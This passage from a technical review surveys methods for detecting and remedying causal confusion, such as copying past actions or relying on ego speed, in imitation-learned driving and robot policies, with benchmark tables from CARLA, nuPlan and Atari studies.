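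Gao, Gao and colleagues found signs of such dependence. Five planners had a "home" simulator, where their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% in the other two simulators. Some of the difference may come from choosing the version that scored best at home, but a good result in the training simulator is still weak evidence of good performance elsewhere.

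### Choosing a remedy

A developer who has found a suspicious dependence can narrow down the remedy in this order:

1. Compare the policy's errors on recorded situations with its errors on situations it reaches itself. If both are high, improve the vision or the model first. If only the second is high, covariate shift is a likely cause.
2. List what the expert could see, hear or remember, and check whether the policy receives it. If something important is missing, add it to the inputs or record an expert without access to it. If neither is possible, use rewards. An instrument is worth trying only when the hidden influence is short-lived, additive noise.
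3. If nothing important is missing, look for recorded frames in which the suspected shortcut and the real cause disagree. If there are enough, a better model or heavier weights on those frames may be sufficient. If there are none, collect new answers from an expert or a teacher.
4. Ask whether the shortcut would still predict the right action when the policy drives. If it would not, as with a copied action, train the policy on its own driving with a signal that covers the affected decision. If it would, as with cones in front of a blocked lane, change the scenes so that the cue and the hazard appear separately, or restrict the policy's use of the cue.

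## Suppressing a shortcut that is already known

Restricting a policy's use of a cue is easiest when an engineer can name the cue in advance. In driving, the cue is usually the car's own past actions or its speed. Both also carry information the policy needs, so most remedies, from deleting the input to rebuilding the network around it, remove some useful information along with the shortcut.

### Leaving the input out

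Deleting the car's past motion from a planner's input works best when the planner receives that motion separately from other road users' motion. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. Their planner uses tracked objects instead of images, so they could delete the car's own past and keep two seconds of history for other road users. They scored each version of the planner from 0 to 100.

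| What the planner knows about its own car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| The same plus speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| The same plus speed and acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| The same plus speed, acceleration and steering | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |

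Using past motion as an input gave the best open-loop score but by far the worst closed-loop scores. The current state also contained a shortcut. In one left turn, changing only the steering-angle input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians made the planned path leave the road.

Deleting past motion from the planner's input helped more when the planner was also trained to recover from small shifts in position. Cheng and colleagues included training examples in which they had moved the car slightly off its recorded position. With replayed traffic, the position-only planner outscored the past-motion planner by 25 points when trained with these examples, but by only 6 points without them (71.9 against 65.8). The examples barely changed the past-motion planner's score, perhaps because it was extrapolating its own motion regardless of its position.

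A camera planner cannot separate the two kinds of motion so easily, because the same frames show both. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) and *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compare policies that see only the current image with policies that also see the six before it. Both teams cloned an automated expert in CARLA and tested the policies in dense traffic on NoCrash. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for these policies and for the remedies explained below.

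| Policy | 2021 test, speed given | 2021 test, speed withheld | 2022 test, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Image history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| History with random dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| History with adversarial training | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| History with more weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| History used to predict the change in action | – | – | 52.0 |
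| History with DAgger (120,000–150,000 expert labels) | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

When policies also received the car's speed, the one given a single image outperformed the one given seven, as the copycat explanation predicts, but the single-image policy nearly always failed without the speed. Removing the image history is therefore an option only if another input supplies the speed. Even then, removing it may harm driving more than the benchmark shows. The 2021 paper notes that the training data came largely from light traffic, where the car's own speed may be the main thing a single image lacks. On a busy road, a policy also needs information about the speed of other vehicles, and without it will tend to misjudge gaps and brake late.

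Removing the speed input as well is even riskier. When Cultrera and colleagues replaced their policy's speed and previous commands with a random vector, its success rate in the training town and weather fell from 90% to 50% in regular traffic and from 50% to 20% in dense traffic.

### Dropping the input at random

A developer can hide an input in some of the training examples instead of removing it from all of them. ChauffeurNet, a planner that Waymo researchers trained on about 60 days of driving, receives its own past positions as a trail of dots on an overhead map. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) warned that such a planner may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows that it is already slowing down. They erased the trail, except for the current position, in half of the training examples, so that in those examples the network has to use other information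 in the scene to decide when to stop. The network still receives the full trail when it drives on the road.

The other half of the examples still reward copying, and because the network can detect whether the trail is present, it could learn to copy when the trail is there and look for the sign only when it is missing. This may be why dropping past frames barely helped in CARLA, where success rates stayed within two points of those for the plain history. An engineer can check by running the planner on the same scenes with and without its history. The dropout has failed if the planner stops for the sign only when the trail is missing.

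Random dropout has worked better on separate numbers such as speed and acceleration. Cheng and colleagues' final planner, PlanTF, encodes each number as its own vector. During training, it randomly drops any vectors except those for position and heading, and an attention layer combines the rest. For the planner that also receives speed, acceleration and steering, this raised the closed-loop score with replayed traffic from about 83 to 86.5. With reactive traffic, the score rose to 80.6, but the paper gives both 74.8 and 77.5 as the score without dropout.

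The advantage over the position-only planner was much smaller, at 86.5 against 86.0 and 80.6 against 79.4. In a set of harder scenes with reactive traffic, the position-only planner scored slightly higher, at 63.1 against 61.7. The extra inputs helped most clearly in the open-loop score, which was 87.1 with them and 81.1 without.

Cultrera and colleagues used a milder method, adding random noise to the speed and the previous commands during training. The noise made little difference in the training town and weather. In a new town with new weather, it raised the success rate from 40% to 58% in regular traffic and from 16% to 28% in dense traffic. The policy still received all its inputs, but the noise made the speed and previous commands less reliable for predicting the expert's next action.

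### Predicting the speed or the reason for stopping

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed reading as an input but also trained the network to estimate the car's current speed from the image. The part of the network that processes the image feeds both this estimate and the driving commands. To estimate speed, it has to pick up visual cues that go with speed, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. The command output can then use these cues too, which should make it less dependent on the speed reading.

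On NoCrash, in the training town and weather, the extra task added 5 points to the success rate on empty roads, 11 in regular traffic and 14 in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it added 24, 2 and 11 points. Some of these gains are smaller than the differences that Codevilla and colleagues found between training runs with different random seeds.

The task needs no extra data collection, because the recordings already contain the speed, and it removes no information. But the policy can still use the shortcut. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars stall, and all the policies in the 2021 comparison had this extra task, including the plain-history policy that copied. Cultrera and colleagues also report a high collision rate for this approach, which they think comes from overcompensating for inertia. A tester should therefore count collisions as well as standstills.

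Their own remedy is to predict the reasons for stopping. The first stage of their network estimates whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. The second stage uses the result to choose the steering, throttle and brake. The table compares the two-stage network's inertia failures with the rates given earlier for a version without the first stage.

| Traffic | Training weather, without the first stage | Training weather, with it | New weather, without it | New weather, with it |
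|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 17% | 1% | 40% | 8% |
| Regular | 9% | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Dense | 16% | 6% | 22% | 4% |

This is a large improvement, but it requires more knowledge in advance. The simulator can label the reason for every stop, but people or another system would have to label real recordings. The method also doesn't help the network with reasons outside the list, such as a fallen branch.

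### Giving more weight to changes

The 2021 method of Wen and colleagues leaves the inputs and the network alone and changes only how much each recorded frame counts. It starts by training a small network ψ to predict the expert's action from the expert's past actions, without any images. It then calculates the error for each frame:

APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)²

The error is large where the expert's action was hard to predict from past actions, such as pulling away when a light turned green. In the simplest version, the cloning loss gives the frames with the largest errors a weight of W and all other frames a weight of 1.

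In the earlier example, the brake changed state in 60 of 6,000 frames, so copying the previous state was wrong in 1% of them. If another policy uses the view of the road but errs in 2% of frames, training would favour copying. If each frame with a change is counted five times, the weighted error of copying rises to 300 out of 6,240, or 4.8%. The other policy's error stays at 2% if its mistakes are spread evenly, so training favours it instead. ALICE also reweights frames, but it needs a simulator to find the weights, while this method needs only the recordings.

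In dense traffic, the weights raised the success rate by about 10 points, whether or not the policy knew its speed. With a speed reading, however, the weighted policy did only about as well as the single-image policy, though it had fewer collisions. Simpler ways of choosing the weights did badly in the same test. Giving more weight to rare actions gave a success rate of 20.3%, and repeatedly giving more weight to whatever the policy got wrong gave 3.0%.

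With a speed reading as input, the weighted policy had slightly higher total error on held-out recordings than the unweighted policy. Its error was lower at the changes but slightly higher on ordinary frames, which are far more numerous. The weighted policy still drove better, so a developer who chose between the two by held-out error would have picked the wrong one.

The method assumes that past actions are the shortcut, so it would not detect reliance on cones or mailboxes. If the weights are too large, the policy learns ordinary driving poorly. Wen and colleagues saw some such policies fail to follow their lane. Errors in the recordings are another risk, because an accidental tap on the brake looks like an important change.

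### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues also focus on changes, but they build this focus into the network. A memory network receives the current frame and the six before it and learns to predict how much the action changes, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. A policy network receives the current frame together with the memory network's internal features, mₜ, and predicts the action itself. Training the policy network does not alter the memory network, so it cannot turn the memory into a store of past actions. During steady driving, rₜ is zero whatever the throttle setting, so learning to predict rₜ does little to make the memory network encode that setting.

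The mathematical aim is for mₜ to contain as much information as possible about the next action beyond what the previous action already gives. This quantity is the conditional mutual information I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). If H stands for uncertainty, then

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ).

The first step holds because, once aₜ₋₁ is known, the uncertainty about aₜ equals the uncertainty about rₜ. The second holds because no longer conditioning on aₜ₋₁ cannot reduce the uncertainty. The network cannot affect H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁), so it raises this lower bound by making rₜ as predictable as possible from mₜ.

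This method had the highest success rate in the 2022 test, 52.0% against 34.1% for the plain-history policy, and also did best in new weather and in a new town. To check directly for copying, Chuang and colleagues took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, as if the car were standing still. The plain-history policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, the policy with weighted changes in 23.0%, and their own policy in 16.2%. Frozen frames also hide how other road users are moving, so the test does not perfectly isolate the effect of the car's own past motion.

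Another of their results fits the explanation less well. When they trained the memory network to predict the previous action itself, which should fill the memory with the shortcut, the success rate was 47.0%, still 13 percentage points higher than with the plain history. Much of the improvement may therefore come from splitting the network in two.

Policies that used only the memory failed every episode. The current frame restores most of the missing information, but a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van appears only in earlier frames. Training favors keeping that information in the memory only if it helps predict a change in the action. If a policy stopped accounting for road users once they were hidden, that would be a sign of this loss.

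### Training against an opponent

The methods so far discourage copying. Wen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the previous action from the network's features altogether. They divide the policy into an encoder E, which turns the current and previous observations into a feature vector eₜ, and a decoder F, which turns eₜ into an action. A third network, the opponent D, is trained to recover the previous action from eₜ. The encoder learns features that improve F's output but make the previous action harder for D to recover.

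In this simple form, the method removes too much. Successive actions are usually so similar that removing information about the previous action, aₜ₋₁, also removes most of the information about the next one, aₜ. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the opponent the correct aₜ. The opponent can guess from aₜ alone that the previous action was the same, so the encoder is penalized only for revealing more about aₜ₋₁ than aₜ already does.

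In the braking example, the guess aₜ₋₁ = aₜ is right in 99% of frames. If the features encode the previous action, the opponent also gets the remaining 1% right, and the encoder is penalized. If they encode only that a pedestrian is standing in the road, the opponent still gets those frames wrong.

The full objective is

min over E and F, max over D: 𝔼[ ℓ(F(eₜ), aₜ) + λ·KL(p_E(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α·ℓ(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁) ].

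The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The last is the opponent's error with a minus sign, so D increases the total by making fewer errors, and E decreases it by causing more. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean μₜ, and the decoder receives only a random sample from it. The KL divergence measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal distribution. Because the loss penalizes the information passed to the decoder, the encoder tends to drop details that do not help predict the action. Wen and colleagues set α to 2 and λ to 0.001, and alternated between updating E and F and updating D.

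They tested the method on the same six simulated robots in which they had found copying. The policies saw the robots' joint positions but not their velocities, so they also needed the previous observation. The table gives the average reward over five training runs.

| Robot | Current observation only | Plain history | History with dropout | Adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
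| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The adversarial method outperformed the plain history on every robot but remained far below the expert on Humanoid. On Hopper, the full method's reward of 1,086 fell to 683 without the bottleneck, 473 without the opponent, and 322 when the opponent did not receive the next action.

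Wen and colleagues also tested whether the features still contained information about the previous action. On Hopper, using the version without the bottleneck, they trained a new network to predict the previous action from the features and the next action. Its error was 0.0060, no better than the 0.0050 it reached from the next action alone. With the plain-history policy's features, the error was only 0.0004. Removing the information about the previous action also raised the error in predicting the expert's next action on held-out data, from 0.0009 to 0.0095. When the opponent was not given the next action, training removed even more useful information, and this prediction error reached 0.0146.

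These gains did not carry over to driving from images. In the three CARLA tests, the adversarial method did 2.7 points better than the plain history in one, 1.7 points better in another and 2.9 points worse in the third. Chuang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works poorly with such large inputs. The opponent's failure to predict the previous action is weak evidence that the features no longer reveal it, since the opponent may not be capable enough. Training a new network to predict the action from the finished features, as in the Hopper test, is a better check.

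The adversarial method can also remove real causes. Suppose the features show that a light has just turned green. Given that the car is now accelerating, the opponent can predict from these features that it was braking before, so the encoder is penalized. The encoder would not be penalized for showing only that the light is green. Chuang and colleagues' method has the same aim but rewards nearly opposite features. Its memory network learns the changes that the adversarial penalty discourages, since aₜ₋₁ can be calculated from aₜ and rₜ.

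### Hiding objects and following the driver's gaze

When the shortcut is part of the image, such as a dashboard light, there is no separate input to drop. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced OREO, which hides whole objects at random. OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a fixed list of 512, where regions that look alike tend to receive the same code. While cloning the expert, it picks codes at random and masks every region that has them, using five different masks per image. Ordinary dropout hides scattered features, so the policy can still detect the object from neighbouring ones. OREO can hide the whole dashboard light, so the policy must sometimes act without it.

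OREO does not require the engineer to say which object is the shortcut, but its codes must separate the shortcut from the real causes. If a red traffic light and the dashboard light share a code, OREO hides them together. OREO also hides pedestrians, which leaves examples where the expert brakes for no visible reason. The policy may then learn to brake based on the surroundings instead. Needless braking at empty crossings would be a sign of this.

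GABRIL marks the likely causes by recording where the driver looks. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, turn the eye-tracking data for each frame into a mask g that is bright where the driver was looking. The mask includes fainter spots for where the driver looked shortly before and afterwards, since people remember what they have just seen and often look next at what is about to matter. The method then adds a term to the cloning loss:

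total loss = cloning loss + λ · average of (M − g)²

Here M is a map of the image network's activity at each place in the image. The extra term encourages activity where the driver looked and discourages it elsewhere. The policy needs no eye tracker when it drives.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 71 minutes of human driving on ten CARLA tasks that they considered especially prone to causal confusion. GABRIL improved the driving score over plain cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new routes, more than any other method they tested. They left OREO out of this comparison because it trained slowly. In 15 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, the average improvement was 27.1% for GABRIL, 11.3% for OREO and 29.3% for the two combined.

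*Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) had already used gaze in simulated driving, to decide which image features to drop during training. The resulting policy drove about 55% further before its first infraction than one trained with uniform dropout. Unlike GABRIL, it needs gaze information while driving as well as during training.

The argument for GABRIL assumes that a driver's gaze depends only on the causes of their actions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that drivers can be distracted. Drivers also look at shortcuts such as roadwork cones, so gaze would probably reinforce PlanT 2.0's tendency to swerve at them. The method may also lose things that drivers notice from the corner of the eye. It isn't designed to stop a policy from copying past actions, because it shows where to look in the image but not which moment matters.

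### Separating ego status from the scene

A further difficulty with end-to-end planners is that ego status can spread through the whole network. In an AAAI 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues describe planners that "drive by inertia" instead of by sight. They argue that this happens because planners such as VAD combine ego status with the camera features early, so ego status reaches every later stage.

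The AdaptiveAD planner has two branches. The scene branch does not use ego status. It builds an overhead feature map from the cameras, detects road users and lanes, and forms a plan. The ego branch includes ego status and plans directly from its own feature map. A final module combines the two plans, guided by the scene branch's features.

VAD adds ego status early because it helps the network line up images taken from different positions as the car moves. Without it, moving objects become blurred. Introducing the two branches therefore raised the average path error on nuScenes from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, though the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. Tang and colleagues then trained the scene branch to reproduce the sharper features of the ego branch, which lowered the path error to 0.58 metres and the collision rate to 0.08%. Two further additions cut the path error to 0.47 metres but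 raised the collision rate to 0.12%.

The tests with false speed readings mentioned earlier show how well the separation worked. For each planner, the table gives the share of its normal Bench2Drive success rate that it kept in these tests.

| Speed reading | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true speed | 78% | 85% |
| One and a half times the true speed | 43% | 50% |
| Zero | 20% | 30% |
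| 100 metres per second | 0% | 0% |

AdaptiveAD was only moderately more robust. On nuScenes, a reading of zero increased both planners' path errors about ninefold. The design does not prevent the final module from favouring the ego branch, and the scene branch can still infer the car's motion from its two seconds of images. About 75% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing the car's current motion works well, so turns are a useful further test. AdaptiveAD's path error was 0.47 metres on straight sections and 0.63 metres in turns, compared with 0.62 and 0.91 metres for VAD.

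### What current planners use

Current planners mostly use the simpler methods. According to Tang and colleagues, SparseDrive and the 2025 planner BridgeAD predict ego status as an extra training task, much as Codevilla and colleagues' network predicted speed in 2019. *CarPLAN* (2026) describes PlanTF's dropout and an approach from PLUTO, a 2024 planner that trains on altered scenes, in which the car ahead is missing or the traffic light has changed, and learns to represent them differently from the originals. PLUTO's approach requires the engineer to name the real causes instead of the shortcut, and the planner can still use the shortcut.

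PlanT 2.0 leaves out the current speed altogether, at the cost of its apparent reliance on the speed limit instead.

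## Searching for the causes by intervention

Most of the remedies above work only if an engineer can name the shortcut in advance. Otherwise, the engineer can look for it by hiding some of the inputs and testing whether the policy drives better without them. De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a search procedure they call targeted intervention, which compares many combinations of inputs without training a separate network for each.

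### Why recordings alone do not reveal the causes

The experiment would be unnecessary if the recordings showed which inputs influence the expert. Causal discovery methods try to infer this from data. One standard test counts an input as a cause if it still helps predict the expert's action when the previous observation and action are known.

De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy's inputs were two real causes of the expert's action and, as a shortcut, the previous action. Individually, the causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the shortcut carried 0.65. Given the previous observation and action, these figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the causes and 0.027 for the shortcut. Under this test, none of the three inputs would appear to influence the expert.

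It fails because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous position, speed and action, so they add no new information even though the expert acts on them. This violates the faithfulness assumption introduced earlier. A fixed destination causes the same problem in driving. It influences the driver, but because it never changes, it adds nothing to the previous observation.

### One policy for every mask

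If the observation is an image, the method first turns it into a short list of numbers, or factors, that should each describe a separate aspect of the scene. It does this with a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image o into n numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | o) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q(z | o) is the encoder's probability distribution over the numbers. The second term is an information bottleneck like the one in the adversarial method, and here it also encourages the numbers to vary independently. A larger β strengthens this pressure, and β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE. De Haan and colleagues train the encoder on frames from both expert and random play, so that it can also describe situations the expert never reached.

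The next step is to train a policy that can work with any subset of the factors. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each factor the policy may use. Each mask is also a hypothesis about the causal graph, in which the visible factors influence the expert and the hidden ones do not. The graph-parameterised policy is a single network f with parameters φ that covers all these hypotheses:

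π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G]; φ).

Here x is the list of factors, and ⊙ multiplies each one by its entry in the mask. Suppose the factors are hazard = 1, brake light = 0 and brightness = 0.7, and the mask (1, 0, 1) hides the brake light. The network receives (1, 0, 0.7) followed by the mask (1, 0, 1). Without the mask, it could not distinguish a hidden brake light from one that is off.

Training minimises the ordinary cloning loss, averaged over random masks:

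𝔼_G[ ℓ(f([x ⊙ G, G]; φ), a) ],

where a is the expert's action and each factor is visible with probability one half. The network learns to copy the light when the hazard is hidden, and to use the hazard when the light is hidden. Nothing in this stage identifies the right mask.

### Scoring masks by driving

To find the right mask, the developer runs the policy with different masks and records the total reward of each run, such as the distance covered without a crash. De Haan and colleagues call this policy execution. It requires no expert and only one reward total per run.

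Take the three factors above and suppose that each mask drives ten routes. The table gives invented numbers of routes completed without a crash.

| Hazard | Brake light | Brightness | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | 1 |
| Hidden | Hidden | Visible | 1 |
| Hidden | Visible | Hidden | 0 |
| Hidden | Visible | Visible | 0 |
| Visible | Hidden | Hidden | 9 |
| Visible | Hidden | Visible | 8 |
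| Visible | Visible | Hidden | 3 |
| Visible | Visible | Visible | 3 |

The method fits a linear score to these results:

R_G ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃.

When all eight masks are tested, each factor's weight is the average result with that factor visible minus the average with it hidden. The weight is 5.75 − 0.5 = 5.25 for the hazard, 1.5 − 4.75 = −3.25 for the light, and 3 − 3.25 = −0.25 for brightness. The best mask keeps every factor with a positive weight, which here is only the hazard.

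Eight masks are easy to test, but 30 factors give 2³⁰ masks, or 1,073,741,824. At one minute per run, testing them all would take about 2,000 years. The linear score has only 31 unknown numbers, 30 weights and the constant b, so it can be estimated from a small sample of masks. The search starts with random masks and refits the weights after every run. It then makes factor i visible in the next run with probability

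σ(wᵢ/τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)),

choosing each factor independently. The temperature τ controls how strongly the search favours masks that have done well. With τ = 1, the weights above would make the hazard visible in 99% of later runs, the light in 4% and brightness in 44%.

This shortcut in the search assumes that each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else is visible. The example violates this assumption, because showing the light loses the policy one route when the hazard is hidden but five or six when it is visible. The weight of −3.25 averages these effects. The search still finds the right answer in this case, but it could go wrong with a factor that is useful only as a substitute for another. If the speed limit helped a policy that could not see its speed and slightly harmed one that could, its average effect might be positive, and the search might keep it. De Haan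 and colleagues defend independence by arguing that the method returns only one mask in the end. That justifies choosing the factors separately, but not adding up their effects.

### Asking the expert instead

The second version of the search replaces rewards with questions to the expert. The developer first lets the policy drive with random masks and collects the situations it reaches. For each situation x, the method measures how much the masks disagree:

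D(x) = 𝔼_G[ KL(π_G(x) ‖ π_mix(x)) ],

where π_mix is the average policy over all masks. The expert then labels only the situations with the most disagreement. A frame with a hazard and no brake light would rank high, because masks that show only the light favour driving on and masks that show only the hazard favour braking. An empty road would rank low.

The method then scores each mask by its error on the expert's answers, using the same linear model. The regression should use the negative of the error, so that a low error gives a high score, but the published pseudocode omits the minus sign. The method uses the expert's answers only to choose between masks, whereas DAgger uses the expert's labels to teach the policy what to do in each new situation.

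### Results in control tasks and games

De Haan and colleagues tested the search on the tasks in which they had added the previous action to the observation. On MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policy execution recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. The final masks kept the true causes and hid the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by trial and error until an opponent network cannot tell its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

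One control took the same kind of network, trained on random masks, and made every factor visible, which amounts to ordinary dropout. This helped on both tasks but did clearly worse than the search, so the choice of mask mattered as well as the training. A more elaborate version also learned from the recordings which masks to favour, but this sped up only the early episodes on MountainCar.

For the Atari games, the β-VAE produced 30 factors for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The search improved the policies for all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy matched one that used the same kind of encoder on images without the added symbol. To see what the Pong mask had hidden, the researchers replaced the hidden factors with random values and decoded the result. The symbol changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

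Expert queries found the right mask on MountainCar and Hopper with few questions, whereas DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. But expert queries led to lower final rewards than policy execution, and they did not work at all on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. A Pong player can move the paddle differently from the expert for most of a rally without losing the point, as long as the paddle is in place when the ball arrives.

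These results show that the search can remove a shortcut researchers planted, but they do not settle Spencer and colleagues' objection that better training would have avoided some of the original failures.

### When the factors are mixed up

The search can hide a shortcut only if the encoder represents it in separate factors. Suppose an encoder outputs hazard + light and hazard − light instead of the hazard and the light. Hiding either number leaves a mixture of the two, and showing both reveals the light, so no mask shows the hazard alone.

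De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by applying a fixed random rotation to its three inputs, which mixes them without losing information. They then either ran the policy for 30 episodes or queried the expert 20 times.

| Search | Separate factors | Mixed factors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy execution | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries | −140 | −165 |

MountainCar subtracts one point for each step, so the mixed factors added an average of 8 steps with policy execution and 25 with expert queries. The researchers give no spread for these averages, and the 8-step difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

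Real images make the factors much harder to separate. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the paper that introduced OREO, retested de Haan and colleagues' method on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. Without trial runs, the method averaged 71.7% of a human player's score, compared with 73.2% for plain cloning. Adding the search raised the scores only slightly. The paper suggests that the β-VAE may have failed to separate the factors.

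The encoder can also lose a cause altogether, because it is trained to reconstruct the image, not to choose the right action. In the same paper, policies cloned on top of a frozen encoder of a related type averaged 41.3% on eight games, compared with 70.8% for policies that learned their own image features. A distant pedestrian occupies only a few pixels, so the encoder could leave one out with little effect on the reconstruction error, and no mask could then restore the pedestrian.

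### The Causal Imitative Model

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of selecting causal factors to driving in the CARLA simulator. They rejected de Haan and colleagues' search because they said the work it required grew exponentially with the number of factors. The number of masks does grow exponentially, but the search uses a linear score to avoid testing them all. Their own method, the Causal Imitative Model (CIM), returns to causal discovery from recordings, without interventions.

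An existing planner called DIM supplies the path, and CIM sets the speed. A β-VAE with β = 6 encodes a small overhead picture of the surrounding traffic into 128 factors. CIM tests each factor for Granger causality, checking whether its past values improve predictions of the car's speed beyond the other information available. Only two factors passed. Varying the first moved the cars ahead and behind in the decoded picture, and varying the second changed the number of cars ahead. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of these two factors, and a controller accelerates or brakes to match it.

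Samsami and colleagues ran 100 navigation tasks in the training town and 100 in a new one. They counted a failure as inertia if the car was almost stationary for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. RIP is another planner, designed for unfamiliar situations.

| Method | Training town: inertia | Training town: collision | New town: inertia | New town: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
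| DIM | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| CIM, two selected factors | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| CIM, all 128 factors | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |

CIM clearly improved on both planners, but selecting causes contributed little, as the last row shows. The total failure rate in the training town was 22% with all 128 factors and 20% with the chosen two. Much of the gain probably came from predicting speed separately, from a picture of other traffic. The speed predictor does not receive the car's own speed, so it cannot simply repeat a reading of zero. Selection helped more when data were scarce. After both versions had adapted to a third town with 100 samples, 29% of tasks failed with two factors and 38% with all 128.

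Separating the factors mattered far more. When an ordinary VAE replaced the β-VAE, 81% of tasks in the training town failed, nearly all because of inertia.

A Granger test identifies true causes only if there are no hidden common causes and no effects within a single time step, as Zeng and colleagues explain. Samsami and colleagues left out traffic lights, arguing that on their busy roads there was usually another car in front at the lights. But a red light slows both the car in front and the expert behind it. Without the light, the test can attribute the expert's braking to the car in front when the light caused it, and a policy that relies on that car may run a red light when there is no car in front.

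### Random masks on a robot's image features

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent successor to the mask search. It added random masks and policy execution to ACT, a network that controls two robot arms. In simulation, one arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. Six other cubes always stood in the same places during training, and the researchers removed them for the test.

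| Policy | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Random masks in training, all features visible in use | 2% |
| Random masks in training, a random mask in use | 48% |
| Random masks in training, mask found by search | 82% |
| ACT trained with varied extra cubes (best setting) | 91% |

A random mask doubled ACT's success rate, and the search added another 34 points. Varying the extra cubes in training worked even better, but it requires new demonstrations and some idea of what to vary.

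Chen and colleagues skip the β-VAE and mask the raw features of an image network. They prove that the rule leading from the true causes to the action is well defined even when the features influence one another. The proof does not rule out features that mix causes with shortcuts, which was the difficulty with the rotated MountainCar inputs. The search also used only 50 episodes for 153,600 features, far too few to estimate a separate weight for each. It found a mask that worked well, but it is unlikely to have identified the individual causes.

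*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) also intervenes to choose a mask, but to find what an agent can control. It makes the agent act at random and keeps the parts of the observation that respond. In a car, this would keep the brake light, which responds to the pedal, and could discard a pedestrian who walks on regardless. An imitating policy needs a mask that discards the brake light and keeps the pedestrian.

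If the causal graph is already known, no search is needed. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) give their algorithms a graph showing, for example, that wind disturbs a simulated robot's compass, so the policy should ignore the compass. The policies reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods without the graph almost always failed. For camera-based driving, someone would first have to draw the graph for that task and find its variables in the pixels.

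### Avoiding dangerous trials

Policy execution tests whether a factor matters by driving without it. In the first trials, which use random masks, a factor that describes pedestrians is hidden half the time. If safe driving requires three separate factors, only one mask in eight leaves all of them visible. This risk would be unacceptable on a public road, and expert queries share it because they also begin by collecting situations with random masks.

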